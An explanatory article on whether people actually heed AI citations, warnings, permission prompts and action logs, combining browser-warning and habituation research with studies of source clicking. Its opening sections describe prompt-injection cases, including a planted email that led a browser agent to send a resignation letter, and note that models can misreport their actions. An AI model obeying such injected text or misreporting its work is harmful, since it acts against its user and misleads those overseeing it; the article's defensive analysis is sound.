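# Do users check what AI systems show them? Citations, warnings, permission prompts and action records as security controls

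## How does a user become part of an AI system's security?

AI products protect their users with backend controls and interface signals. Backend controls, such as a filter that blocks suspicious text or an access rule that keeps an assistant out of the payroll folder, work without the user. Interface signals include a link to a source, a warning under the text box, a request for permission before a payment and a record of what the software did. They stop nothing unless the user reads them and acts on them. Computer security researchers have long called a person with this job the "human in the loop", and they have studied how people perform it. When an AI system acts on a user's behalf, the user has to judge its actions as well as its answers.

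### An assistant that handles email

An agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, for example by sending email, running commands or using a browser. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe its usual parts as a language model that plans, tools that carry out the plan, a perception component that converts files and web pages for the model to process, and a memory.

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to answer the emails that came in overnight. The model cannot open the inbox itself, so it writes a structured request, or tool call, that names a tool (email search) and supplies the inputs (unread, since yesterday). Ordinary software runs the search and returns the result. The model then writes the next call, perhaps to a sending tool with a recipient and a text, and the cycle repeats until the job is done. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a published standard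 for connecting models to tools, the model chooses the tool and can invoke it automatically based on the context and the user's prompts.

The user's instructions and the emails an agent reads both reach the model as text. In a prompt injection, a third party exploits this by hiding instructions in content the agent will read, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of an agent working through an overnight inbox, where an attacker's email misleads it into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that worked in the company's own tests of its browser agent. A planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an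 out-of-office reply, the agent found the planted email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI has since trained the agent against such attacks, but it expects that prompt injection, like ordinary scams, will probably never be fully solved.

In November 2025 OpenAI had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection on any scale. By October 2026 it had appeared in real phishing emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed, though Barracuda did not say how large the campaign was. Each email carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for the AI assistant that summarises the inbox.

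### Five signals and what they ask for

An attentive user could still have stopped the resignation letter if something on the screen had signaled a problem. Five kinds of such signals are common enough to need separate names.

| Signal | What the email user sees | What the user has to do | Failure it should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A notice that AI can make mistakes, or an alert about one message | Treat the output as possibly wrong; avoid the hazard | Misplaced trust, or a danger that software has spotted |
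| Citation | A link from a line of the summary to the email behind it | Open the source and compare | A claim that the source does not support |
| Permission prompt | A request to approve or refuse one outgoing email | Read the recipient and the contents, then decide | An unwanted action, before it happens |
| Action log | A list of steps: searched, opened, replied | Follow the steps and spot the one that does not belong | A wrong turn during the task |
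| Tool receipt | A signed record of one search, with its time and number of results | Compare the agent's account with the record | An invented call, a wrong count, a false "nothing found" |

Permission prompts put the most direct demand on the user. OpenAI's agent pauses before it completes a purchase or sends an email, and OpenAI asks users to check that the action looks right and that any information in it is appropriate to share. On sensitive sites, a "Watch Mode" stops the agent if the user leaves the browser tab.

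Action logs require more reading. In Magentic-UI, the web agent that participants used in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), the log has a description of each action, linked to a screenshot from that moment, and a live view shows what the browser is doing.

A log often includes the agent's own stated reasons, and a model can misreport what it did. Tool receipts are meant to address this problem. In the design described in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the software that runs the tool also writes the record and signs it with a key the model cannot access, so the model cannot produce a valid receipt for a search that never took place. Basu gives the example of an agent that reports three emails from Alice about the deadline. This report claims that a search ran, that it returned three results, and that the emails are about the deadline. The last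 claim may be the model's own inference. Software compares the report with the receipts and gives the user a label, from "Fully Verified" down to "Ungrounded", so the user has less to do than with the record alone.

### The steps between a signal and a prevented harm

In the example of the stolen bank statements, the agent might show a permission prompt before it sends them. To stop the theft, the user has to notice the prompt, understand that two attachments are about to leave the mailbox, and doubt that sending them is part of the task she gave the agent. She then has to open the attachments or look closely at the address, and she has to spot the problem, which she may miss if the attacker's address resembles her accountant's. Finally, she has to refuse permission.

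A signal that does well on any one step can still do poorly overall. If 80% of the users who reach each of the six steps complete it, about 26% (0.8 to the sixth power) complete them all and stop the attack. At 90% per step, about 53% do. These rates are invented for illustration.

Most of the thinking about such chains comes from work on older software. In 2008 Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, adapted a model from the science of warnings to computer security. Her framework starts with a communication, which may be a warning, a notice, a status indicator, training or a policy. Each sits somewhere on a scale from passive (an icon changes colour) to active (the user cannot go on without responding). Permission prompts sit at the active end, and citations and logs near the passive one. Distractions may then drown the communication out, or an attacker may block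 or fake it. If it arrives, the outcome depends on several things about the person:

- **Delivery:** whether the user notices the signal and attends to it for long enough. Habituation, the fading of attention to something seen often, does its damage here.
- **Processing and application:** whether the user understands the signal, knows what to do about it, and can remember and apply that knowledge later.
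- **Intentions:** whether the user believes the signal and thinks it worth an interruption.
- **Capabilities:** whether the user has the knowledge, skill or software that the response requires.
- **Behaviour:** whether the user carries out the response correctly and can tell that it worked.

Background and experience affect all of these. Cranor offers the framework as a checklist for finding likely failures and warns against reading it as a strict sequence, because people skip and repeat steps.

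She applied it herself to browser warnings about phishing sites and found several kinds of failure, which need different repairs. One version of Internet Explorer displayed a passive warning a few seconds after the page loaded, and typing anything dismissed it, so some people dismissed the warning before they saw it, which is a failure of delivery. Other people, who had never heard of phishing, took the warning for a temporary fault and kept clicking the link in the email, which is a failure of comprehension. One person read the warning and reasoned that, since the browser still offered a way through, "it couldn't be that bad". Everyone who understood the warning and decided to heed it managed to do so. A designer could not have distinguished these failures just by counting how many people reached the fake site.

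Those warnings differ from most AI signals, though, because software had already judged the site suspicious and the user only had to believe it. A citation or an action log includes no such judgment. The user may work out from it that something is wrong, so security depends far more on the middle of the chain, where the user becomes suspicious, checks and finds the problem.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, provide terms for the user's part. They write about chatbots' answers, but the terms fit an agent's actions equally well. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking the answer against other evidence. They distinguish attempted from successful verification, because a person can check an answer and still miss the error. Reliance is whether the answer affects what the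 user decides.

Skepticism, verification and reliance do not always go together. A user may suspect an answer, lack the time to check it and use it anyway. Another may reject an answer out of general distrust, without knowing what is wrong with it. That user avoids the harm this time but would have rejected a correct answer too. A study that records only the final decision cannot distinguish careful users from merely distrustful ones, and most studies record little else. Blanchard and colleagues' table of 18 studies marks all 18 as examining reliance, six as examining verification and two as examining skepticism.

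Li and colleagues measured some of the earlier steps in an experiment that gave 303 people realistic tasks with secretly compromised agents. One was a mail agent that leaked private information in a reply and then deleted the evidence. Among participants who had seen only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% reported noticing anything questionable, including those who answered "unsure", and only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. A general sense of danger did little to help participants notice attacks. They rated the agent that wrote medical reports as the riskiest of the nine, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks on that task.

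### Two layers and the risk that remains

How much a weak user layer matters depends on what else stands in the way. Let *p* be the probability that an attack arrives which would do harm if nothing stopped it. Let *b* be the share of such attacks that the backend controls catch, and *u* the share that the user catches. The risk that remains is

*p*(1 − *b*)(1 − *u*).

Suppose 1,000 attacks would all succeed if nothing stopped them (*p* = 1 for each), and the backend catches 90% of them. The other 100 reach the user. If users catch half of those (*u* = 0.5), 50 attacks do harm. If they catch a tenth (*u* = 0.1), 90 do. Evidence from Li and colleagues suggests that even a tenth may be too high for people with only a disclaimer to guide them, since noticing something odd is only the first step in stopping an attack. However, participants in an experiment with a simulated mailbox also have less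 to lose than they would at home.

The formula also shows that harm falls in proportion to the share of attacks a layer misses. If users stay inattentive, at *u* = 0.1, raising the backend from 90% to 95% halves its misses and cuts the harm from 90 attacks to 45. That is slightly better than raising *u* to 0.5, which would cut the harm to 50 attacks.

All of this assumes that the layers fail independently, so that users recognise the same share of the attacks the backend missed as of attacks in general. But the two shares may differ. If users can recognise 500 of the 1,000 attacks, those 500 might all be ones the backend had already stopped, in which case all 100 that it missed do harm. The 500 might instead include all 100 missed attacks, in which case none do. A designer therefore needs to know *u* for the attacks that get past the backend, which a general test does not measure.

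Users may be more likely to miss an attack when the software has missed it too. The email that Barracuda analysed came from a public-sector domain and had matching sender and recipient addresses, which helped it past filters that judge by reputation. It also looked like ordinary internal correspondence, so the same features would probably reassure a reader. If the hidden instructions worked, the assistant's summary could present the message as urgent, which would make the user's judgement worse. Li and colleagues argue that people who have delegated a task are badly placed to resist this, because they now ask whether the task is done rather than whether it is safe.

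The Model Context Protocol requires applications to treat tools' descriptions of their own behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A permission prompt that repeated an untrusted description could show the user an attacker's words just as they decide whether to approve an action.

### One safeguard among several, or the only one

The current version of OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the user as one of several safeguards. The company trains its models to ignore injected instructions, runs automated monitors, uses sandboxes and link checks, and also asks users to confirm actions. A careless approval therefore does harm only if the other safeguards have missed the attack. Users can also reduce the risk before any attack arrives, for example by keeping the agent logged out of their accounts while it browses, so that it has less to give away.

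Other products may rely much more on the user. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications show the inputs before a call is sent. Because these are only recommendations and the standard leaves the design of the interaction to developers, one product that follows it could ask before every outgoing email while another never asks. The standard does require the servers that provide tools to validate inputs and control access.

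Whether the user is the only safeguard also depends on the attack. An access rule that lets an agent send email allows both an out-of-office reply and a resignation letter, because both use the same permitted tool. A sandbox does not help either, since the agent needs to send email to do its job. If the model follows the planted instruction and no monitor flags it, *b* is zero for that attack however many controls the product has, and the remaining risk is *p*(1 − *u*). If users caught a tenth of 1,000 such attacks, 900 would get through.

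Cranor advised designers, before building anything, to list every point at which security relies on a person. They should try to automate each one, study how people could fail at whatever is left, and then reduce those failures. They should then repeat the process, because an imperfect filter they rejected at first may look better once they know how people perform. She still expected people to make some decisions, mainly those that depend on context a computer lacks, such as whether an attachment is suspicious given who sent it and why. The resignation letter is a decision of that kind, because the user knows at once whether she meant to resign, provided she reads the prompt.

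## Why do people stop checking?

Before AI agents began asking for permission to act, banks, browser makers and phone companies already relied on their customers to notice when something was wrong. Researchers tested how well this worked, mostly between 2006 and 2018, and many current ideas about AI warnings and permission prompts come from their experiments. The results varied more than their reputation suggests, with almost everyone ignoring the security signal in some studies and nine in ten people obeying it in others.

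### A bank login with the safeguards removed

For *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues invited 67 customers of one bank to a Harvard classroom and gave them small online banking tasks, such as looking up the date of their last statement. Over three logins, software on the laptop removed or replaced the bank's security signals, more conspicuously each time.

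In a study of online banking, researchers first hid the padlock and the "https" in the address bar. All 63 participants whose behaviour they could verify still typed their passwords. The researchers then removed the picture that each customer had chosen and that the bank told customers to look for before logging in, replacing it with a maintenance notice. Of 60 participants, 58 typed their passwords. Finally, the researchers showed participants a full-page browser warning against continuing, and 30 of 57 went ahead.

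Some participants used their own accounts, and others played a doctor using a test account. Of those with their own money at stake, 8 of 22 (36%) went past the final warning, compared with 22 of 35 role players (63%). Telling some role players that the doctor worried about his password did not make them more careful. Laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate how readily people dismiss a warning. They exaggerate much less about the missing picture, since 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts logged in without it. Nothing on the screen prompts users to look for something that is missing, and the same is true when an AI summary leaves out a citation.

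The clues came in a fixed order, so everyone who reached the warning had already encountered two other oddities, and the clues can't be compared cleanly. Signals can also interfere with each other, as when one participant ignored the browser's warning because his picture then appeared as usual.

*Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009) studied certificate warnings, which browsers show when they cannot confirm a site's identity. This happens when an attacker intercepts the connection, but also when the site's owner has set up the server badly. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) summarises the results. Fewer than half of 409 people in an online survey said they would continue past such a warning. In the laboratory, where 100 people had to look up information, 90% continued to their bank's site in Firefox 2, 90% in Internet Explorer 7 and 55% in Firefox 3, which had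 a redesigned warning. For a university library's site, the figures were 95%, 100% and 60%. On both sites, the share who continued was at least 35 percentage points lower with the redesigned warning than with either of the others, while in each browser it differed by at most 10 points between the bank and the library.

### Warnings that most people obeyed

Results like these gave users a reputation for being oblivious to warnings, and Akhawe and Felt tested whether it held outside the laboratory. Using data from people who had agreed to share usage statistics with Google or Mozilla, they counted 25.4 million warnings that appeared during ordinary browsing, mostly in May and June 2013. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the page.

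| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site imitates another to steal passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate (the browser cannot confirm the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most warnings for five of the six warning types. The Firefox certificate figure is the least reliable because it comes from about 11,000 warnings shown to users of pre-release versions.

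Differences in accuracy probably explain part of the pattern. Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a Google list that was almost always right, whereas many certificate warnings were false alarms. An earlier study found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered one because they were misconfigured. A user who clicks through may have judged correctly that the site is safe, and Akhawe and Felt's data don't distinguish that user from a careless one.

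People bypassed 70% of certificate warnings in Chrome but 33% in Firefox. The number of clicks required, one in Chrome and three in Firefox, probably does not explain the gap. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to Firefox's one, yet more people bypassed Chrome's. Of those who had made the first two clicks on Firefox's certificate warning, 84% made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, and that further clicks rarely change their minds. Firefox's picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in the warning's title may have deterred people more than the extra clicks did.

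Some of the gap comes from which warnings each browser counted. Chrome blocked certain important sites outright when their certificates failed, so users had no warning there to turn back from. This could account for up to 15 of the 37 points. Firefox also remembered exceptions, while Chrome repeated the warning on each visit. Someone who turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite the warning therefore clicks through 50% of warnings in Firefox (one of two) and 90% in Chrome (nine of ten).

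Experiments that varied the design under the same conditions give firmer evidence. Akhawe and Felt describe one by Egelman and colleagues, who sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people. None of those who saw Firefox's interrupting warning fell for the attack, compared with 45% of those who saw Internet Explorer's interrupting warning and 90% of those who saw its passive one. The samples were small, but a difference that large is hard to attribute to chance.

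Most of the disagreement between laboratory and field studies has ordinary explanations. Browser makers had replaced several of the worst warnings by 2013, partly because of the earlier studies. Being in a laboratory also encourages people to click through warnings. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the certificate experiment, 80% of Firefox users continued to their bank, and 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

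### Lists of permissions and requests for consent

Browser warnings appear when software detects a possible threat. Android phones in 2011 showed a list of permissions for every new app, harmless or not, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. These lists are a closer match for an AI agent that requests permission before every action. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported a survey of 308 users and interviews with 25 others, whom the researchers watched install apps on their own phones in a coffee shop.

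Of 24 people observed installing a coupon app, four looked at the permissions. Ten knew the list existed but did not look, and ten had never noticed it. In the survey, a similar share, 17.5%, reported that they had looked at permissions the last time they installed something.

Users also had to understand the permissions they looked at. Only eight of 302 people answered all three multiple-choice questions about permissions correctly, although the marking was strict and about half of all answers contained at least one right choice. When the researchers asked 25 people whether a familiar app could send text messages without the owner's knowledge, nine answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. The layout misled people. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit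 card as knew that it let the app make calls.

In the survey, 57% of respondents claimed to have cancelled an installation because of permissions at least once. The researchers asked for details in the interviews, and five of 25 people could give them. Two of those five understood few or none of the permissions they read aloud. Only two of the 25 paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and had acted on them.

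Two of the people who had never read the Android list took it for legal terms of use. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, found signs of the same reflex when they showed twelve versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People agreed more often when the dialog looked more like a software licence agreement. Polite wording and buttons that stressed the voluntary choice reduced consent, although social psychology predicts that polite requests get more agreement. Böhme and Köpsell infer that years of compulsory licence screens had trained users to accept anything that looked like one. They could not observe this training directly, but they used response times and visits to the help page to distinguish considered answers from automatic ones.

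A newer experiment complicates Akhawe and Felt's view of extra clicks. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomised the design of cookie banners and found that hiding an option behind extra clicks strongly shifted people towards easier options. Random assignment makes this the better evidence on clicks in general. The two findings are compatible if effort matters mainly to people without a strong preference. Three clicks would then do little to deter someone determined to reach a website, even though an extra click can sway someone who hardly cares about cookies.

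### Habituation

Habituation starts in perception, before the user has decided anything. The visual system processes a warning fully the first time it appears, but the brain responds less when the same image returns. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes this effect, known as repetition suppression, as the neural counterpart of habituation. The user presumably relies increasingly on memory of earlier warnings, and so is less likely to notice a new detail, such as an unfamiliar recipient. The decline continues if nothing bad follows.

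In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used a brain scanner to measure habituation to warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. People habituated much less to a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance each time, and a separate experiment that tracked mouse movements showed the same advantage. The difference helps rule out fatigue as the cause, because participants who had merely grown tired of the session should have tired of the changing warning too.

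A single session cannot show how attention to warnings changes over days, when people have time to recover. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs Over Time?*, therefore followed participants through a five-day week with brain scans and eye tracking. Attention still declined, and the changing warning kept its advantage throughout. In a summary quoted in Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018), the researchers add that attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the week's decline, and that four variations of the warning were enough to sustain attention.

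Attention measured in a scanner does not directly show what people decide on a phone. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured whether people obeyed permission warnings on their mobile devices during a three-week field experiment. Obedience fell substantially with the standard warnings and much more slowly with warnings whose appearance changed. According to BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), the changes led people to heed warnings 20 percent more of the time. However, a new colour or layout does not help people understand a warning, and the Android users who did look at permissions often had no idea what they meant.

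Akhawe and Felt's field data fit this account. In Chrome, the most common certificate error made up 56% of certificate warnings. People bypassed it 82% of the time, and about half of those decisions took no more than 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 18% of the warnings, and people bypassed them 57% of the time, with half of those decisions taking up to 2.7 seconds. Surprise could also explain the difference, since an expired certificate often appears on a site that worked normally the week before.

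The habit also spreads from one product to another, as the licence-like consent dialogs suggest. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (Böhme and Grossklags, 2011) treats attention as a scarce resource that many programs draw on. Each false alarm or needless question leaves less attention for all other warnings, and the company that asked the question does not bear the loss. A developer who adds a prompt to an AI agent "to be safe" may weaken the prompts that matter, and people who supervise coding agents are likely to develop approval fatigue.

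### Rare targets

A person can look carefully at every item and still miss a bad one because bad ones are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) that people who seldom found a target when searching images often failed to notice it when it did appear. They had tasks like baggage screening and mammography in mind.

Two adjustments contribute to these misses. After many empty searches, people give up sooner on each one. They also demand more evidence before calling something a target, because most of their earlier suspicions were wrong. Suppose a user reviews 2,000 outgoing emails, one of which is harmful. As invented rates, say a harmful email has a 90% chance of seeming odd to her and a harmless one has a 5% chance. She will be suspicious about 100 times and right at most once. Each time she investigates and finds nothing, she learns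 to take the feeling less seriously. By the time the harmful email arrives, it seems odd in the same way as 50 or 100 earlier false alarms.

Her results give her little reason to keep checking. If she approved all 2,000 emails unread, she would be right 99.95% of the time, because only one is harmful. A diligent reviewer who caught that email but wrongly blocked two harmless ones would be right 99.9% of the time.

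Changing the look of the prompt may restore attention lost to habituation, but it doesn't change the proportion of bad emails. Better backend controls make that proportion even smaller. This is worthwhile because fewer attacks reach the user, but it probably also makes her less likely to recognise the ones that do.

### Automation complacency and the pull of the main task

People who supervise a reliable machine tend to check it less than they should. Researchers call this automation complacency, and much of the evidence comes from aviation and laboratory tasks modelled on it. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and attributed complacency mainly to how people divide their attention.

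According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency appears when a person supervising a machine has other work that competes with the monitoring. The machine performs well, so she moves her attention to the tasks that visibly need her. She then checks its output less often and misses any failure that falls between two checks. Because she misses it, her trust in the machine stays high, and she has no reason to return to closer monitoring. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

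One possible reason people stop checking is automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's advice replace one's own search for information. It can lead a person to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an email user may miss a suspicious message because the assistant's summary leaves it out and she never opens the inbox. Automation bias can also lead a person to follow a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it. The same user might pay a fraudulent invoice because the summary labels it urgent.

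Sampling and rarity compound each other. If the user reads one draft in five and spots half of the harmful ones she reads, she catches a tenth of all harmful drafts. That matches the weak user layer (*u* = 0.1) in the earlier arithmetic, and she might still think she checks regularly.

Checking security usually competes with the task the user came to do. People go to a bank's website to pay a bill, and security is at most a condition of paying it. In one experiment that Akhawe and Felt cite, 16 people were asked to browse normally, and eye tracking showed that none of them looked at the padlock. When a warning interrupts a task, the user still has the original goal in mind and looks for the control that lets her return to it. In Chrome, 47% of the people who clicked through a certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read a paragraph. Those who turned back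 took longer, with 47% of them deciding within 3.5 seconds.

Asking for permissions at a different time does not clearly help. Android's designers asked at installation because they expected people to dismiss constant prompts during use, but Felt and colleagues found that most users dismissed the installation screen too. Asking earlier also meant that users could not know what the app would use each permission for.

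Even so, people don't ignore everything. When Firefox users chose to bypass a certificate warning, they unticked the box for a permanent exception 21% of the time, so a fair number were still wary.

### When skipping the check is reasonable

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argued that much of what security experts call carelessness is good judgement about how to spend one's time. Following security advice takes every user time and effort every day, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims.

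Herley gives the example of an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clear up. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes each per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow uses more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack. Herley estimated that if people spent one minute a day reading web addresses to avoid phishing, their time would be worth about a hundred times all phishing losses. American banks also reimbursed most victims, so careful customers were largely protecting the bank's money.

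Parts of Herley's argument are dated. Herley found no evidence that any certificate warning seen by users was a true alarm, which made ignoring them sensible. The malware and phishing warnings that Akhawe and Felt studied were nearly always true alarms, and most people obeyed them. The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest, because a warning that appears only when danger is likely takes users very little time in total. Herley's argument is strongest against advice that applies all day, such as "always check the address" or "always verify what the AI tells you".

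A simple rule captures the choice for a single check. Let *p* be the chance that an item would cause harm, *L* the loss if it does, *d* the chance that a check finds the problem in time, and *c* the cost of checking. A check is worth making if

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

If an outgoing email has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a $200 loss, and a check finds half of such problems, checking saves an average of 5 cents (1/2,000 × $200 × 0.5). A check that takes about 25 seconds costs 10 cents at the $14.50 an hour that Herley used to value people's time, so the user does better to send the email unchecked. If the possible loss is $20,000, the same check saves an average of $5, fifty times its cost, and skipping it is a serious mistake. At this probability, detection rate and cost, checking breaks even when the possible loss is $400.

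The other mechanisms affect *d*, the user's chance of spotting a problem. If habituation and rarity reduce it from 0.5 to 0.1, checking the $200 email returns one cent. A person who has become bad at checking therefore has less reason to check, at least where the stakes are small.

The main objection to the rule is that users cannot tell the two cases apart. The permission prompt for a lunch invitation may look just like the one for an email with bank statements attached, and an attacker will try to make the dangerous prompt look like the others. Telling them apart takes most of the effort that the user hoped to save. Suppose one prompt in 100 carries the $20,000 risk and the rest carry the $200 risk. Checking all 100 costs $10 and prevents $9.95 of expected losses, so a user who treats them alike can justify skipping them all. A user who could recognise the dangerous prompt without effort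 would check only that one, spending 10 cents to prevent $5 of expected losses.

Users also don't know *p*, the probability that an item is harmful, and they can't reliably estimate it from experience. If 1 in 2,000 items is harmful, about 61% of people who handle 1,000 items will not see a harmful one, so their own experience will give them no reason to think the risk is above zero.

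## How often do people open the sources an AI cites?

Readers can use a citation to catch an error only if they open the source and compare it with the claim. Browsing records show how often people open the source. The best-known records concern Google. Since 2024, it has put AI-written summaries called AI Overviews at the top of many result pages, with links to some of their sources.

### Clicks on Google's summaries

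*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb et al., 2026), a Pew Research Center study, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. The participants came from a panel recruited by postal address to resemble the population, and they had agreed to run tracking software on their own devices. They made 91,121 visits to Google result pages, covering 68,879 distinct searches. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary.

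People clicked a source cited in an AI summary in about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to those pages and 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after a page with a summary (26%) than after one without (16%).

The software recorded the addresses people visited but not their mouse clicks, so the researchers inferred the clicks. In April they ran the same searches again and collected up to three of the links cited in each summary. If the next address a person visited after the original search matched one of those links, they counted it as a click on a cited source. They did so even if the page also appeared in the ordinary results, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, an earlier account of the same data.

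These rules could make the 1% too low or too high. They miss clicks on a fourth or later source and on any link that Google had replaced by April, but they count people who scrolled past the summary and opened the same page from the ordinary results. Even if the true figure were several times higher, it would still be small.

The comparison between 8% and 15% is less reliable because Google does not show summaries at random. It produced one for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of one- or two-word searches. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website, while someone who asks how long to boil an egg wants a number and might not click anything even without a summary. The researchers adjusted for the length and form of each search and for each person's habits. For short, simple searches, the odds of clicking a result were still roughly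 half as high when a summary appeared. They could not adjust for what people wanted, and they make no causal claim. Google rejected the findings, blaming "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to the trade publication PPC Land.

A later experiment showed that AI summaries reduce clicks to outside websites. Agarwal and Sen (2026, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*) recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and had them install a browser extension. The extension hid the summary from a randomly chosen group and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it made 0.38 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.61 for people who could not. These searches led to no outside click 72% of the time when the summary was visible and 54% of the time when it was hidden. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered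 no summary, as expected if the summary caused the difference.

Agarwal and Sen did not count clicks on cited sources separately, but their totals include clicks to outside websites from anywhere on the page. Any visits that came through the citations therefore did not make up for the visits the summary replaced. PPC Land describes a June 2026 revision in which people paid attention to the websites they reached for about as long whether or not the summary was hidden, so the lost visits were not just brief glances.

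The relative drop in clicks was fairly similar in the two sets of records, at 47% in the Pew data and 38% in the experiment, but the click rates were further apart. In the experiment, 28% of searches with a summary led to at least one outside click, while in the Pew data only about 9% of visits led to a click on any listed link. Part of the gap comes from what each team counted. If someone clicks a result, returns to the list and then gives up, Pew counts two visits and one click, while Agarwal and Sen count one search with a click. Pew also had to match addresses against results collected weeks later. The research firm SparkToro, cited by UCLA Anderson Review, estimates that up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to an outside website. That is closer to the experiment, where the figure for all searches in the control group was 60%.

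In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the extension replaced ordinary search with AI Mode, Google's conversational interface, for a third group. Of 12,507 conversations, 70% included no click to an outside website, and the average was 0.36 clicks per conversation. A conversation can contain several questions, so the rate per answer was lower. Many people in this group removed the extension or found a way around it, and Agarwal and Sen treat the result as exploratory.

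### When checking is the task

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine chat systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and judge whether each answer was accurate. The researchers did not mention the references, so the students chose whether to use them. Unlike these students, most people who search for something do not set out to test the answer.

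The rates at which students hovered over or clicked references stayed below 25% on all nine systems. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and about 12% for clicking. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references the researchers had rated as poor.

The paper's main text does not say whether these rates are percentages of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if students clicked 12% of references, they opened about one per answer. If they instead clicked a reference in 12% of answers, they opened nothing in about seven out of eight answers.

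Twelve students at one university are too few to rank the systems or estimate how often the public checks sources, and the systems date from July 2025. Mouse tracking also misses students who read a source's name without pointing at it. The students may have felt able to judge answers to some questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, without help. Still, the study suggests that asking people to judge accuracy is not enough to get them to check the sources.

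Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, ran a larger test in which they knew which answers were wrong. Each of 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer, with working links, appeared next to each question. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. They could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

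Most people either always opened ordinary web pages (pages other than chatbots and AI summaries) or never did. Eighty-two participants opened them for all six questions, 63 opened none, and 54 opened them for only some questions. Neither the correctness of the chatbot's answer nor the particular question had a detectable effect on whether people opened one. The best predictor was general trust in chatbots, and people who trusted them more were less likely to open an ordinary page. The researchers measured trust after the task, though, so some people may have reported low trust because they had just caught the chatbot making mistakes.

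People in this experiment were hardly more likely to check wrong answers than correct ones, which is worrying for security. Someone who checks half of all answers can still catch most of the wrong ones if they choose the answers that seem suspicious.

When the researchers asked participants how they had decided whom to trust, 115 of the 199 described checking under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong. About half as many, 54, opened ordinary pages for only some questions. The two numbers need not match exactly, because some people checked in other ways, such as by using a second chatbot.

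Participants rarely opened the chatbot's own links, which made up 1% of the ordinary pages they visited, or roughly 20 of about 2,000 visits based on the paper's averages. People who wanted to check an answer started over with a search, which the button made easy.

More searching did not make people more accurate. One likely reason is that the researchers chose questions on which websites disagree, and had the chatbot give the wrong answer that appeared most often in search results. For example, a participant who doubted the chatbot's claim about Asian elephants could easily find a page that repeated it, although the correct answer was bottlenose dolphins. Searching would probably help more with questions that a single reliable page can settle.

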